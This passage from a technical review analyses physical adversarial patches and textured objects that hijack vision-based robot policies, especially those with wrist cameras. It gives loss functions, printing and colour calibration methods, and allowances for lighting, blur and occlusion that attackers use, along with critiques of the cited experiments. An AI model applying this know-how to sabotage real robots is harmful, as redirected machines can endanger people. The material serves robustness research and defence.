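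The attack did much more harm than a random patch. Across five policies and four groups of LIBERO tasks, the average success rate was 96% without a patch, 81% with a random patch beneath the target object, and 37% to 38% with the two optimised versions. But a patch 25 cm wide is much larger than a typical sticker. In the worked example, it would span 61 pixels from 80 cm away and 194 pixels, or three quarters of the image's width, from 25 cm away.

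The results also depended heavily on where the patch lay. With the same optimised patches at three other spots on the table, away from the target object, success was still 72% to 87%, about the same as with a random patch under the object. The camera's movement could explain this, because a hand reaching for an object keeps whatever lies beneath it in view and moves the camera towards it. Another possible explanation is that the patch always lay beneath an object during optimisation, which may not have prepared it for other places.

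The experiments don't test a version that replaces the projection with random pasting and keeps everything else the same. They therefore can't establish that the accurate geometry makes the attack strong, since its loss or placement may matter more.

### Are two-dimensional transformations enough?

An attacker can probably skip the simulator, because a flat sheet always appears in a camera image as a perspective warp (a homography) of its printed pattern. If the attacker pastes the patch into stored images under random warps with a wide enough range of sizes and angles, the warps cover every view of the sheet that a wrist camera could have. This requires no three-dimensional model of the scene and no access to the robot.

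The geometric part of this argument is correct. But random warps change the view of the patch without changing the view of everything else to match. For example, they will paste a patch that fills a tenth of the picture into an image taken from 80 cm, where the can is still small, although no real camera position gives that combination. Part of the optimisation is then wasted on impossible images, and covering a wider range of views makes the patch weaker. If the policy has two cameras, independent warps will also make the patch look like two different sheets.

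Stored images also come from undisturbed runs, and a patch that works takes the robot off those paths. Better warps can't fix this. Ye and colleagues tested the effect in simulation, with patches fixed in one region of the picture. One version of their attack learned from a fixed set of recorded images and target actions. The other periodically ran the robot under the current patch and learned from the situations it reached. On layouts that neither version had trained on, the first had a redirection rate of 49.6% and the second 62.4%.

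Still, both arguments are about how well an attacker can prepare a flat patch, and better preparation will not help if the flat patch itself is the limit. A test of whether it is the limit would need a flat patch prepared with an accurate three-dimensional simulation and viewed from many angles by a wrist camera.

### A flat patch with every advantage

Lee, Yoon and colleagues (2026) ran such a test at the Korea Advanced Institute of Science and Technology (KAIST) for *Beyond the Patch*. They mainly propose printing the attack on the whole surface of an everyday object instead of on a flat sheet, and they needed a fair flat patch to compare it with.

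A simulated floating gripper with no arm has to reach a can of tomato soup while a mustard bottle with the attacker's texture stands nearby. The policy, which learned by trial and error in simulation, passes images from a camera on the gripper through ResNet18, a small image network. Lee and colleagues ran 500 rollouts of 60 steps in each setting. They started only from positions in which the policy reached the can without the attack, so nearly all failures should be due to the altered object. They report how often the gripper failed to reach the can and how often it went to the bottle instead.

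They optimised the texture with white-box access. In each round, their version of EOT runs the policy for 10 steps in four scenes with the current texture on the bottle, and it uses the views the camera passes through rather than views from a fixed list. The standard simulator draws the scene, a second, differentiable renderer draws the bottle, and the program combines the two pictures. The optimisation took 10,000 rounds and about five hours on one consumer graphics card.

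For comparison, Lee and colleagues optimised a flat patch, using only the top face of a thin box and the same renderer and procedure. Its training therefore also had accurate perspective, realistic movements and a loss built for a moving camera. In the table below, a viewing angle of zero means looking straight at the patch. The angle is presumably the one at the start of the rollout, since it changes as the hand moves. The second column gives the flat patch's apparent area as a share of its face-on area, calculated for the middle of each range of angles.

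| Viewing angle | Area the flat patch keeps | Flat patch: redirected | Flat patch: failed | Textured object: redirected | Textured object: failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–10° | 100% | 73.0% | 77.0% | 78.0% | 79.0% |
| 10–20° | 97% | 61.4% | 74.4% | 74.0% | 80.0% |
| 20–30° | 91% | 54.8% | 66.8% | 62.0% | 77.0% |
| 30–40° | 82% | 46.4% | 65.0% | 64.0% | 74.0% |
| 40–50° | 71% | 31.0% | 56.6% | 60.0% | 70.0% |
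| 50–60° | 57% | 27.0% | 51.8% | 51.0% | 62.0% |
| 60–70° | 42% | 15.0% | 48.8% | 40.0% | 55.0% |
| 70–90° | 17% | 10.6% | 44.2% | 34.2% | 56.6% |
| Mean | | 39.9% | 60.6% | 57.9% | 69.2% |

When the camera sees a flat patch at an angle, the patch loses its power to steer the robot faster than it loses visible area. At 40 to 50 degrees from head-on, it keeps 71% of its pixels but only 42% of its original redirection rate. The angled view squeezes the patch in one direction, which probably causes some of this loss by distorting the pattern as well as shrinking it. Lee and colleagues attribute the loss to the shrinking and distortion together.

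Tilt reduces the task failure rate much less than it reduces the attacker's ability to send the robot somewhere in particular. At the steepest angles, the flat patch redirected about one robot in ten, but 44% of robots still missed the can.

Steep angles also lowered the textured bottle's redirection rate, from 78% to 34.2%, a drop of 44 points compared with 62 for the flat patch. Being flat therefore explains only part of the patch's decline. Low, oblique starts also make redirection harder for any object, possibly because the can is more prominent in those views.

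The flat patch was optimised with a better simulation than random two-dimensional warps could provide, yet its redirection rate still fell by six sevenths between the frontal and the steepest views. No choice of warps is likely to recover that loss, because the pixels are missing from the image. Random warps may well be good enough for views within about 30 degrees of face-on, where the flat patch kept most of its strength. Lee and colleagues did not optimise a second flat patch with random warps, so they have no evidence on this.

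These results call for some caution because the textured object's percentages are whole numbers in seven of the eight rows. With 500 rollouts, only about one in five should be. The pattern could come from rounding or from running only 100 rollouts. With 100 rollouts, the 5-point gap at 0 to 10 degrees would be indistinguishable from chance, but the 29-point gap at 40 to 50 degrees would still be far too large for chance.

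### Optimising from far to near

Fine detail disappears with distance, so optimising a patch for all distances at once creates a conflict, because close views favour fine patterns that only add noise to distant ones. Lee and colleagues therefore optimise in five stages, starting with distant views to set the coarse pattern and moving closer to add detail. Each stage draws its starting distances from a bell-like distribution between 25 and 80 cm. The centres of the five distributions are roughly 72, 63, 53, 42 and 33 cm, assuming that they stretch evenly over the range.

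They compared this far-to-near schedule with uniform sampling of all distances and with a near-to-far schedule. The table shows redirection rates for the textured bottle by starting distance. The last two columns, discussed below, show the average error in the robot's movement per step under the far-to-near texture and the failure rate caused by a texture optimized with an untargeted loss.

| Starting distance | Far to near | All distances at once | Near to far | Movement error, far to near | Failures, untargeted texture |
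|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25–36 cm | 61.6% | 56.0% | 54.4% | 0.53 | 15.0% |
| 36–47 cm | 76.6% | 69.2% | 59.2% | 0.51 | 8.0% |
| 47–58 cm | 82.2% | 73.8% | 67.4% | 0.45 | 10.2% |
| 58–69 cm | 84.2% | 75.0% | 64.8% | 0.40 | 8.4% |
| 69–80 cm | 97.4% | 94.6% | 89.4% | 0.35 | 34.4% |
| Mean | 80.4% | 73.7% | 67.0% | 0.45 | 15.2% |

The far-to-near schedule did best at every distance, beating uniform sampling by 6.6 points on average and the reverse order by 13.3. In the reverse order, the later coarse stage blurred fine detail already in the texture. Each mean comes from 2,500 rollouts, so differences this large are not rollout noise. They could still be optimisation noise, because the table appears to use only one texture per schedule, and a second run from another starting pattern might score a few points higher or lower. Wiyatno and Xu averaged over ten posters for this reason.

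The schedule should matter for flat patches too, because distance reduces detail whatever the object's shape. But Lee and colleagues ran this comparison only on the bottle.

### Keeping the object in the picture

A patch can't influence a camera that no longer has it in view. Lee and colleagues chose a loss that deals with this by steering the hand towards the patch. Its main part, in simplified notation, is

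$$L_{\text{pose}} = 1 - \cos(\mathbf{v}_{\text{hand}}, \mathbf{v}_{\text{object}}) + 0.1 \, \lVert \mathbf{p}_{\text{object}} - \mathbf{p}_{\text{next}} \rVert$$

The vector $\mathbf{v}_{\text{hand}}$ is the direction in which the hand would point after the policy's next action, and $\mathbf{v}_{\text{object}}$ is the direction from the hand's next position $\mathbf{p}_{\text{next}}$ to the attacker's object at $\mathbf{p}_{\text{object}}$. The loss is smallest when the hand points at the object and moves close to it. During a successful attack, the object therefore stays in the camera's view and appears larger with every step.

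A second, smaller loss rewards textures that shift saliency from the soup can to the bottle. Saliency is an estimate of which image regions most affect the policy's output. When the two losses conflict, the program removes the conflicting part of the gradient before the update. The mean redirection rate was 78.1% with the pose loss alone, 73.8% with the saliency loss alone, and 80.4% with both.

Lee and colleagues also optimised a texture with an untargeted loss, which only pushes the action as far as possible from the correct one and draws the policy's attention away from the can. That texture redirected 0.04% of rollouts, compared with 80.4% for the targeted texture, but this gap is nearly automatic because the untargeted texture was not optimised to attract the hand. Failure rates are a fairer comparison, and they still differ widely, at 81.8% for the targeted texture and 15.2% for the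 untargeted one. Lee and colleagues explain that the untargeted texture disturbed the policy only occasionally, and that the policy recovered once the bottle had left the camera's view.

This matters for most of the patches described so far. When the camera is fixed, an untargeted attack's patch stays in view whatever the arm does. When the camera is on the wrist, the attack can defeat itself, because the large movement error it causes may carry the camera away from the patch.

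### Why close starts were harder to attack

The share of rollouts that the texture redirected rose with the starting distance, from 61.6% at 25 to 36 cm to 97.4% at 69 to 80 cm, even though an object at 30 cm covers about six times as much of the image as it does at 75 cm. The error in the robot's movement per step was larger for close starts (0.53) than for distant ones (0.35), as the difference in projected size would suggest.

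Lee and colleagues do not explain this, so the following is inference. A hand that starts far away takes more steps to arrive, so a weak pull at each step can add up to a large change of course. A distant camera also keeps both objects in the picture for longer. From 30 cm, a 60-degree camera covers only about 35 cm of the scene, so one wrong step may push the bottle out of view and leave the policy with only the can to act on. At close range, the can also fills more of the image and has more influence on the policy.

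Rollouts that start far away may also be more likely to fail under any disturbance. The untargeted texture caused 34.4% of rollouts to fail when they started 69 to 80 cm away, but at most 15.0% from any nearer distance. If so, part of the 97.4% reflects how difficult long approaches are for this policy rather than how well the texture works from far away. Counting how many steps the bottle stayed in view for each starting distance would help separate these explanations.

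### Whether an ordinary object would do the same

Lee and colleagues report no test with an unoptimised texture for either the bottle or the flat patch. The untargeted texture can partly stand in for one, since it also made the bottle look strange. It caused 15.2% of rollouts to fail and almost never drew the hand to the bottle, so an odd-looking bottle alone is unlikely to explain most of the 81.8% failure rate or any appreciable part of the redirections.

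The flat patch has no such substitute, so its 44% failure rate at the steepest angles could come partly from having an unfamiliar box in the scene. The redirection rates are less open to this explanation, because a policy that was merely disrupted would not be expected to go to that box in particular.

### Other lights, other networks and a real robot

Lee and colleagues used textured objects in all of their remaining tests, so those tests don't show how a flat patch would perform under the same conditions.

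In simulation, the standard texture redirected 79.1% of rollouts. The rate was 77.0% under brighter light, 67.8% under dimmer light, 75.6% with added image noise and 77.9% with varied backgrounds. Textures for a dog-shaped and a duck-shaped object reached 60.0% and 63.2%. When Lee and colleagues gave the policy a stereo pair of cameras instead of one, the rate was 63.3%. The bottle's texture also transferred to policies built on other image networks, with rates between 56.7% and 71.2%. Several of these figures, such as the one for noise (75.57% before rounding), don't correspond to a whole number of successes in 500 rollouts, so they may be averages over groups of different sizes.

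For the physical tests, the group used a Fetch robot with a RealSense depth camera on its wrist, and randomised the lighting during optimisation. The robot had to reach a soup can in setting A and a cube-shaped object in setting B, while the attacker's object, a cube or cylinder with an optimised texture, stood nearby. Each combination got 30 trials, covering five starting positions of the hand and six positions of the attacker's object. The gripper counted as reaching an object if it came within 10 cm of it and no other object was closer. The table converts the published percentages into numbers of trials.

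| Condition (30 trials each) | A: redirected | A: failed | B: redirected | B: failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Textured cube | 18 | 22 | 15 | 18 |
| Textured cylinder | 22 | 23 | 16 | 19 |
| Object moved during the task | 14 | 18 | 12 | 15 |
| 40% to 70% of the object hidden | 13 | 17 | 11 | 15 |
| Steady dim or bright light, five levels | 16 to 17 | 20 to 22 | 14 to 16 | 18 to 20 |
| Changing light from a monitor | 11 | 15 | 10 | 15 |

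For the cube and the cylinder under normal conditions, 71 of 120 real trials (59%) ended at the attacker's object, compared with 74% in simulation for the same four combinations. Lee and colleagues attribute the gap to differences in lighting, shadows and print quality. They don't report how often the real robot reached its target with no attacker's object present, so an unknown number of the recorded failures would have happened anyway. They also didn't test a plain cube or cylinder on the real robot. The simulated bottle is some evidence that the policy doesn't go to unrelated objects, but a real policy that has to cope with new lighting and new objects might.

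If 15 of 30 trials succeed, the true rate could plausibly lie anywhere between about 33% and 67%, so the differences between the dim and bright settings mean little. Lee and colleagues also report a redirection rate of 50.33% for the first dim setting in A, which is impossible with 30 trials, since 15 successes make 50.00% and 16 make 53.33%. The figure is most likely a typing error, and the table leaves it out.

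The drop under changing light is probably real. Across both settings, the robot went to the attacker's object in 21 of 60 trials (35%) while a monitor kept changing the illumination, compared with 52% under steady light.

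## How are changing light, printed colours and motion blur allowed for?

Geometry determines which camera pixels show the patch, and the printer, light and camera determine their colours. The patch therefore has to work under changes in colour as well as changes in view.

### From the optimiser's colour to the network's input

A simplified model of the whole chain, applied to each colour channel, is

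$$y = D\big(F(e\,(\ell\, r(p) + g) + n)\big)$$

Here $p$ is the colour the optimiser chose, $r(p)$ is the share of light that the printed ink and paper reflect, $\ell$ is the room light and $g$ is glare. The camera gathers this light for an exposure $e$, and the sensor adds noise $n$. The function $F$ is the camera's image processing, and $D$ resizes the result for the network.

| Stage | What it does to the patch |
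|---|---|
| Ink | replaces colours that the printer can't make with the nearest ones it can |
| Paper | limits how bright the lightest areas get; glossy paper adds glare |
| Room light | brightens, dims or tints the patch, perhaps unevenly |
| Lens | softens edges, especially when the camera is too close to focus |
| Sensor | adds noise, and clips very bright areas to white |
| Camera processing | fills in missing colours, removes noise and adjusts the colour balance and tone |
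| Resizing | averages neighbouring pixels, which reduces both noise and fine detail |

Glare reduces a printed patch's contrast more than dim light does. Suppose the white areas of a patch reflect 85% of the room light and the black areas 5%, a ratio of 17 to 1. Halving the room light halves both values, so the ratio stays the same. Glare that adds the equivalent of 20% of the room light to both areas raises them to 105% and 25%, and the ratio falls to about 4 to 1. A camera can correct for dim light with a longer exposure, but no exposure setting restores the contrast lost to glare.

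### The colours a printer can make

In *Printability-Constrained Adversarial Decals for Near-Nadir Aerial Perception*, Shrestha, Mahima and Perera (2026) measured how printing changes colours. Their attack is a printed decal on a vehicle's roof, meant to hide the vehicle from networks that analyse aerial images. They printed a chart of 216 colours spaced evenly over the range a screen can show, scanned it, and compared each printed colour with the intended one.

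The median colour difference was 14.4, on a scale where people can notice a difference of roughly 1. For one colour in twenty it was 24.9 or more. Average colourfulness, measured as distance from grey, was 46% lower in the printer's range than in the range that would have been assumed during optimisation (32.7 against 60.1).

An attacker can add a penalty for unprintable colours to the optimisation. A common version, the non-printability score, compares the patch with a fixed list of colours that printers can generally make. Shrestha and colleagues used the colours that they had measured on their own printer:

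$$L_{\text{gamut}} = \mathbb{E}_u\big[\max\big(0,\; \min_k \Delta E(\delta(u), c_k) - \Delta_{\text{ref}}\big)\big] \,/\, \Delta_{\text{ref}}$$

For every point $u$ on the patch $\delta$, the program finds the closest measured ink colour $c_k$ and the difference $\Delta E$ between the two. It does not penalise differences smaller than the tolerance $\Delta_{\text{ref}}$. A second penalty uses a softened minimum, so that the two nearest inks both affect how the colour is updated. If only the nearest ink counted, the gradient would never move the colour towards a different one.

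Limiting a patch to printable colours did not consistently weaken it in tests by Shrestha and colleagues. They optimised one patch with the full range of screen colours and another with the measured printable colours, kept 17 other settings the same, and repeated each run from three random starting points. They then subtracted the failures caused by an unoptimised decal of the same size. The printable patch was clearly stronger against three of the six networks that label every pixel with one of a fixed set of classes, by 12.0 percentage points in the largest case. The full-range patch was stronger against a network that takes its class as a written description and against two of four object detectors, though neither patch had much effect on any detector.

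Tests of eleven further patches found no trend with the number of colours, across palettes of 3 to 32, and more colourful palettes were not reliably better. But palettes with the same number of colours, lightness and colourfulness, differing only in hue, had net success rates from 3.5% to 13.6%. Which colours a printer can make therefore seems to matter more than how many. These comparisons were in simulation, where the full-range patch kept colours that a printer would have changed, so it would probably do worse when printed than its score suggests.

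### Why the printed decals settled little

Shrestha and colleagues also printed decals at a reduced scale, stuck them on die-cast model vehicles and photographed each vehicle with and without its decal. None of the decals succeeded. The simulated success rate was only 12.1%, so the printed decals might all have failed by chance even if they worked as well as the simulated ones.

If the true success rate is $p$, the probability of no success in $n$ independent trials is $(1-p)^n$. The largest rate that remains plausible is the one at which this probability drops to a chosen level $\alpha$:

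$$p_{\max} = 1 - \alpha^{1/n}$$

Shrestha and colleagues report an upper bound of 13.3% on the printed decal's success rate, which is above the simulated 12.1%. With the usual $\alpha$ of 5%, that bound corresponds to no successes in 21 trials. At a true rate of 12.1%, 21 trials would give about 2.5 successes on average, and none about 7% of the time. The result is therefore compatible with either no loss or total loss of effectiveness from printing. Three more failures would have pushed the bound just below the simulated rate, but the size of the gap would have remained very uncertain. A more effective decal would have made a better test, because a drop from 80% shows up in far fewer trials than a drop from 12%.

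### Fitting a colour map to a photographed chart

An attacker can also measure several stages at once. The attacker prints a chart of known colours and photographs it, ideally with the robot's own camera, as Ye and colleagues did. Each square then gives a pair consisting of the colour sent to the printer, $c_k$, and the colour that the camera recorded, $c'_k$. A standard fit finds the function $h$ that minimises the total squared error:

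$$\min_h \sum_k \lVert h(c_k) - c'_k \rVert^2$$

The function $h$ takes three numbers (red, green and blue) and returns three. In *TRAP* it is a small neural network:

$$h(c) = W_3\,\sigma\big(W_2\,\sigma(W_1 c + b_1) + b_2\big) + b_3$$

The matrices $W_1$, $W_2$ and $W_3$ take the three colour values to 16 intermediate values, then to 16 more, and back to three. The function $\sigma$ keeps positive numbers and shrinks negative ones. With the offsets $b_1$ to $b_3$, the network has 387 adjustable numbers. Ye and colleagues used a third-order polynomial instead. They don't write it out, but in its general form the red channel is

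$$h_R(R,G,B) = \sum_{i+j+k \le 3} a_{ijk}\, R^i G^j B^k$$

with similar sums for green and blue. That makes 20 coefficients per channel and 60 in all, so the polynomial needs fewer chart squares than the network does. The network can follow sharper bends in the relation between screen and camera colours, but a small chart may lead it to fit noise in the photograph.

During optimisation, the program passes the patch's colours through the colour map $h$, then warps the patch and pastes it into the image. The gradient also flows back through $h$. If two screen colours look alike once printed, $h$ maps them to nearly the same value, so swapping one for the other does not improve the objective. A good colour map therefore has much of the same effect as a printability penalty.

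The colour map holds only for one printer, one kind of paper, one camera and one lighting condition. It also requires the attacker to photograph a chart in the robot's surroundings, which takes more access than a visitor who leaves a sticker on the table would normally have. *TRAP* shows pictures in which the calibrated patch looks much more like the real one, but neither paper compares success rates with and without the map, so its effect on the attack is unknown.

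### Random brightness, contrast and noise

Attackers usually cover the remaining variation by sampling it in EOT. The customary transformation is

$$t(p) = \operatorname{clip}_{[0,1]}(a\,p + b + \eta)$$

where $a$ changes the contrast, $b$ the brightness, and $\eta$ is random noise drawn separately for every pixel. Wang, Yao and colleagues (2022), in *A Survey on Physical Adversarial Attack in Computer Vision*, list ranges in common use: 0.5 to 1.5 for contrast, −0.25 to 0.25 for brightness and −0.15 to 0.15 for noise, with pixel values running from 0 to 1.

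These ranges favour bold patterns. Two neighbouring areas with values of 0.9 and 0.1 differ by 0.8, and a contrast of 0.5 reduces the difference to 0.4, still well above the noise. At the same contrast, areas with values of 0.55 and 0.45 end up only 0.05 apart, and noise of up to 0.15 in either direction can hide that difference in any single pixel. Optimising over many such samples therefore pushes the values of neighbouring areas far apart.

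In *Targeted Physical Evasion Attacks in the Near-Infrared Domain*, Zimmer, Lachnit and colleagues (2025) use a narrower range, varying the lightness of the image by up to 20% either way to allow for a camera that exposes slightly too much or too little. Their attack shines infrared light through a printed film onto traffic signs instead of using a printed patch, but they give reasons for most of their settings. The light on the signs they measured varied 60-fold, from 100 to 6,000 lux. A 20% range can still be reasonable, because a camera adjusts its exposure so that its images end up similarly bright in dim and strong light.

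Ye and colleagues combine their colour map with random brightness and Gaussian noise, but give no ranges for either. *TRAP* uses EOT but doesn't list the transformations. It shows its patch working in different lighting, but gives no success rates. Neither paper gives enough detail to compare its settings with the ranges above or to reproduce its patch.

### Penalising fine detail

Random noise discourages faint patterns, but a pattern can be bold and still too fine for the printer and camera. The total variation penalty discourages sharp changes between neighbouring pixels:

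$$TV = \sum_{\text{pixels}} \sqrt{D_{\text{right}}^2 + D_{\text{below}}^2}$$

For each pixel of the patch, $D_{\text{right}}$ is the difference in value between that pixel and its neighbour to the right, and $D_{\text{below}}$ is the difference from the neighbour below.

A patch of 4 by 4 pixels whose left half is black (0) and right half white (1) has a total variation penalty of 4, because four pixels differ from the pixel to their right. A chequerboard of the same size has a penalty of about 18.7, because every pixel differs from those beside, above and below it. Both patterns are half black and half white, but from far away the chequerboard looks grey, while the black and white halves of the other patch stay distinct.

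The penalty's weight decides how much attack strength the optimiser gives up for smoothness. *TRAP* reports a measure of how much fine detail remains in the patch, for four weights:

| Weight of the penalty | High-frequency ratio |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.283 |
| 1 | 0.253 |
| 10 | 0.016 |
| 100 | 0.004 |

Nearly all of the fine detail disappeared between smoothness weights of 1 and 10, and the real-robot patches used a weight of 100. The paper reports that the smooth patches remained effective but doesn't give a success rate for each weight, so the table doesn't show how smoothness affects success. A related method, which builds the patch with a small image-generating network, also gives smoother patterns. Its printed patch succeeded in 17 of 50 trials, compared with 19 of 50 for the patch optimised pixel by pixel.

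Total variation takes no account of the camera's distance. Shrestha and colleagues therefore add a limit that does, based on how many patch pixels fall inside one camera pixel:

$$\rho = \frac{R\,g}{s}$$

The ratio $\rho = gR/s$ is the number of patch pixels that fit across one camera pixel, where $R$ is the number of pixels along one side of the patch, $s$ is the length of that side, and $g$ is the width of ground that one camera pixel covers. The decal has 256 pixels along a 2-metre side, and a camera pixel covers 5.6 cm, so $\rho$ is 7.2. The program blurs the patch to match before pasting it. With the other constraints added, the optimiser controls 1,386 numbers, instead of the 196,608 in a full-colour patch of 256 by 256 pixels.

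If the 10 cm patch in the earlier example has 256 pixels along each side, its $\rho$ is about 10.6 when the 60-degree camera is 80 cm away and 3.3 when it is 25 cm away. No single limit suits both views, and the far-to-near schedule of Lee and colleagues is one way to handle this.

### Simulating the camera's own processing

Two cameras can turn the same scene into noticeably different images. In *Revisiting Adversarial Patches for Designing Camera-Agnostic Attacks against Person Detection* (2024), Wei, Wang and colleagues used two cameras and four phones to photograph people holding printed patches. An older patch hid the person from the detector YOLOv5 in 35% of the pictures from a Canon camera and in none from an iPhone. A random-noise patch never hid anyone.

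The cause they examined is the processing that turns raw sensor readings into a finished picture. Ordinary processing software has no usable gradient, so they trained a neural network to imitate it, using 2,270 pairs of images from an open-source simulator. Six settings control the imitation, covering colour, tone and noise removal. They then optimised the patch against the least favourable settings:

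$$\max_{P}\; \min_{\Theta}\; L\big(N(A(x, f_{\text{ISP}}(P; \Theta))),\, y\big)$$

Here $f_{\text{ISP}}$ is the simulated processing with settings $\Theta$, $A$ pastes the processed patch $P$ into the image $x$, $N$ is the detector, and $L$ measures how far its output is from the correct detections $y$. The program alternates between 20 steps of improving the patch with the settings fixed and 20 steps of changing the settings to weaken the patch. EOT would instead draw the settings at random and maximise the average of $L$.

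In 120 photographs for each patch, 20 from each device, the printed patches hid the person this often:

| How the patch was optimised | Success, six devices together | Lowest and highest for one device |
|---|---|---|
| No simulated processing | 70.0% | 55% to 85% |
| Simulated, random settings | 68.3% | 50% to 80% |
| Simulated, least favourable settings | 95.8% | 90% to 100% |

Simulating the camera with random settings, as EOT usually does, made no measurable difference in the photographs, while searching for the worst settings raised success by about 26 points. The random settings did help somewhat in digital tests, so they may still be useful. The 120 photographs carry less information than 120 independent trials because they come from four sessions, with five pictures per device in each, and pictures from the same session resemble one another. Still, a 26-point gap that appears on all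 six devices is unlikely to be chance.

Wei and colleagues describe the camera's processing as a natural defence, but their digital results are mixed. The older patch succeeded in 19.7% of cases on unprocessed images and in 22.9% to 38.3% under four simulated cameras. Random noise also succeeded more often under all four, which suggests that some of the rise came from the detector working less well on processed images.

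It is unclear how far this carries over to robots, because the experiment used still photographs of people and the simulation leaves out exposure time, aperture and the sensor's sensitivity setting. The method is most useful to an attacker who has no access to the robot's camera and has to guess which one is on the arm, since an attacker who can photograph a colour chart with that camera has little need for a patch that works on every camera.

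### How far a moving camera smears the patch

While the camera gathers light, the hand may move, and each point on the patch then spreads into a line. If the camera moves sideways at speed $v$, with an exposure time $\tau$ and at a distance $d$ from the patch, the smear in the image is

$$b = \frac{f\,v\,\tau}{d}$$

pixels long, where $f$ is the focal length in pixels. The table uses the earlier camera, with a focal length of 194 pixels. The speeds and exposure times are assumptions chosen for illustration; 33 milliseconds is the longest possible exposure for a camera that takes 30 images per second.

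| Sideways speed | Exposure | Smear on the paper | Smear in the image from 80 cm | Smear in the image from 25 cm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 m/s | 10 ms | 1.0 mm | 0.2 pixels | 0.8 pixels |
| 0.25 m/s | 10 ms | 2.5 mm | 0.6 pixels | 1.9 pixels |
| 0.25 m/s | 33 ms | 8.3 mm | 2.0 pixels | 6.5 pixels |
| 0.50 m/s | 33 ms | 16.7 mm | 4.0 pixels | 12.9 pixels |

The smear on the paper is $v\tau$ long at any distance. Close up, it covers more pixels, but so does the patch. Distance still matters because the camera resolves less detail from farther away. From 80 cm, the camera already loses stripes narrower than about 4 mm, so an 8.3 mm smear removes little more. From 25 cm, it could otherwise show stripes of 1.3 mm, and the same smear removes most of that extra detail. Blur therefore harms a patch most in close views, where the patch covers the most pixels.

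For a pattern of smooth stripes that repeats every $q$ millimetres across the direction of movement, blur multiplies the contrast by

$$\frac{\sin(\pi v \tau / q)}{\pi v \tau / q}$$

The table gives the contrast that remains. A "reversed" pattern has light stripes where the dark ones should be.

| Distance from one light stripe to the next | 2.5 mm smear | 8.3 mm smear | 16.7 mm smear |
|---|---|---|---|
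| 40 mm | 99% | 93% | 74% |
| 20 mm | 97% | 74% | 19% |
| 10 mm | 90% | 19% | 17%, reversed |
| 5 mm | 64% | 17%, reversed | 8%, reversed |

A pattern survives motion blur well if each repeat is at least two or three times as long as the smear. With an 8.3 mm smear, a 10 cm patch has room for about four or five pairs of light and dark stripes. Stripes parallel to the movement keep all of their contrast, but an arm moves in several directions during a task, so broad blobs are safer than stripes.

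Motion blur also depends on how the hand moves. When the hand descends at 0.25 m/s straight towards a patch in the middle of the image, the patch's edges move only about 1.3 pixels in 33 milliseconds from 25 cm away. Tilting the hand at 45 degrees per second blurs the patch more, because it shifts the whole image by about 5 pixels in the same time, whatever the distance. From 80 cm away, that shift equals 21 mm on the paper, a fifth of the patch's width.

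An attacker can include blur in EOT by averaging $K$ shifted copies of the image:

$$\tilde{x}(u) = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=0}^{K-1} x\big(u - \tfrac{k}{K}\,\mathbf{b}\big)$$

The vector $\mathbf{b}$ gives the length and direction of the blur. Each blurred pixel is a weighted sum of sharp ones, so the gradient passes through this step as it does through the warp. The program should blur the whole picture, since a real camera never blurs only the patch.

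Choosing how much blur to sample is harder. Zimmer and colleagues give ranges for most of their transformations and derive some from road conditions, assuming, for example, a sign about 2 metres high and a camera at 1.5 metres. They allow tilts of up to 35 degrees. They also add motion blur but don't list its length. They report success from a vehicle moving at up to 30 km/h, but a car drives mostly towards a sign, which blurs the image much less than sideways movement would.

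They kept to effects with a justified range because, they write, overly complex transformations make it hard for the optimisation to converge. Wider ranges make EOT harder to optimise in general, but their optimiser probably makes the problem worse. It works without gradients, moving small squares at random and keeping any change that improves the classifier's score. A white-box attacker with gradients might be able to handle more variety. For a wrist camera, the hand's recorded speed at each moment would justify a blur range better than a guess would, and it would put long smears on the fast parts of the path.

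### Glare, the arm's shadow and automatic exposure

Neither *TRAP* nor Ye and colleagues mention motion blur, glare, the arm's moving shadow or automatic exposure among the effects they model. Blur from camera movement matters little for *TRAP*, whose two cameras stood still at the front and side of the robot, but glare, shadows and automatic exposure can affect fixed cameras too. Shrestha and colleagues include random shine and differences in paper, which shows that glare can be part of the optimisation, but their simulated camera doesn't move and their images contain no motion blur.

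Random brightness imitates shadows poorly because it changes the whole patch by the same amount. An arm reaching over the table casts a shadow whose edge crosses the patch and moves with the arm. This adds a strong boundary between a lighter and a darker side, which is not part of the optimised pattern. A program could imitate this with little computation by drawing a random line across the patch and darkening one side.

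Automatic exposure is harder to imitate because it depends on the patch. Suppose a camera keeps the picture's average brightness at 0.5, and a dark patch with an average brightness of 0.2 is placed in a scene that averages 0.5. If the patch covers 12% of the picture, the average drops to 0.46 and the camera brightens everything by 8%. If it covers 75%, as the 25 cm patch in *One Patch, Many Policies* would from 25 cm away in the earlier example, the camera brightens everything by 82%, and the background rises from 0.5 to 0.91. The object the robot is reaching for could then look washed out. This might help an attacker who only wants the robot to fail, but it would also shift the patch's colours away from those assumed during optimisation.

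A camera in a dim room usually exposes for longer, which also blurs the patch more for the same arm movement. An EOT program that samples brightness and blur independently will train on many combinations that the camera rarely produces, and on too few of the dark, heavily blurred views that are common in a dim room.

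## What happens when the arm or an object hides the patch?

During a pick-and-place task, a camera often sees only a corner of the patch or none of it. The patch can then influence the policy only through another camera that has it in view. Poor light and motion blur, by contrast, weaken a patch that the camera can still see.

### How a patch disappears from each camera

The arm can pass in front of the patch, an object can sit on it, or the wrist camera can move until the patch is out of its view. If a robot has both a wrist camera and a third-person camera, the patch is rarely entirely hidden from both at once.

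| What happens | Wrist camera | Third-person camera |
|---|---|---|
| The arm reaches across the patch | usually still sees it, because the camera looks out past the gripper and the fingers cover only a small part of the picture | loses the part behind the arm |
| An object stands on the patch | loses the part under and around the object, more as the hand comes down | loses the part under and behind the object |
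| The hand lifts that object | loses whatever lies below the object, which stays in the picture | sees the patch again, except behind the arm |
| The hand moves away from the patch | loses all of it | sees it as before |

How much an object hides depends on the size of the patch. Suppose a can 7 cm wide and 10 cm tall stands in the middle of a square patch, and the wrist camera looks straight down from above the can. The can's lid is closer to the camera than the table is, so it hides a circle on the table that is wider than the can:

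$$\text{hidden width} = \frac{w\,H}{H - h}$$

Here $w$ is the width of the can, $h$ its height and $H$ the camera's height above the table.

| Camera position | Share of a 10 cm patch hidden | Share of a 25 cm patch hidden |
|---|---|---|
| 80 cm above the table | 50% | 8% |
| 40 cm above the table | 68% | 11% |
| 25 cm above the table | 93% | 17% |
| 40 cm above the table, can in the gripper with its lid 15 cm from the camera | 100% | 44% |

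Lifting the can exposes the patch to the third-person camera but hides more of it from the wrist camera, because the can is then close to the lens.

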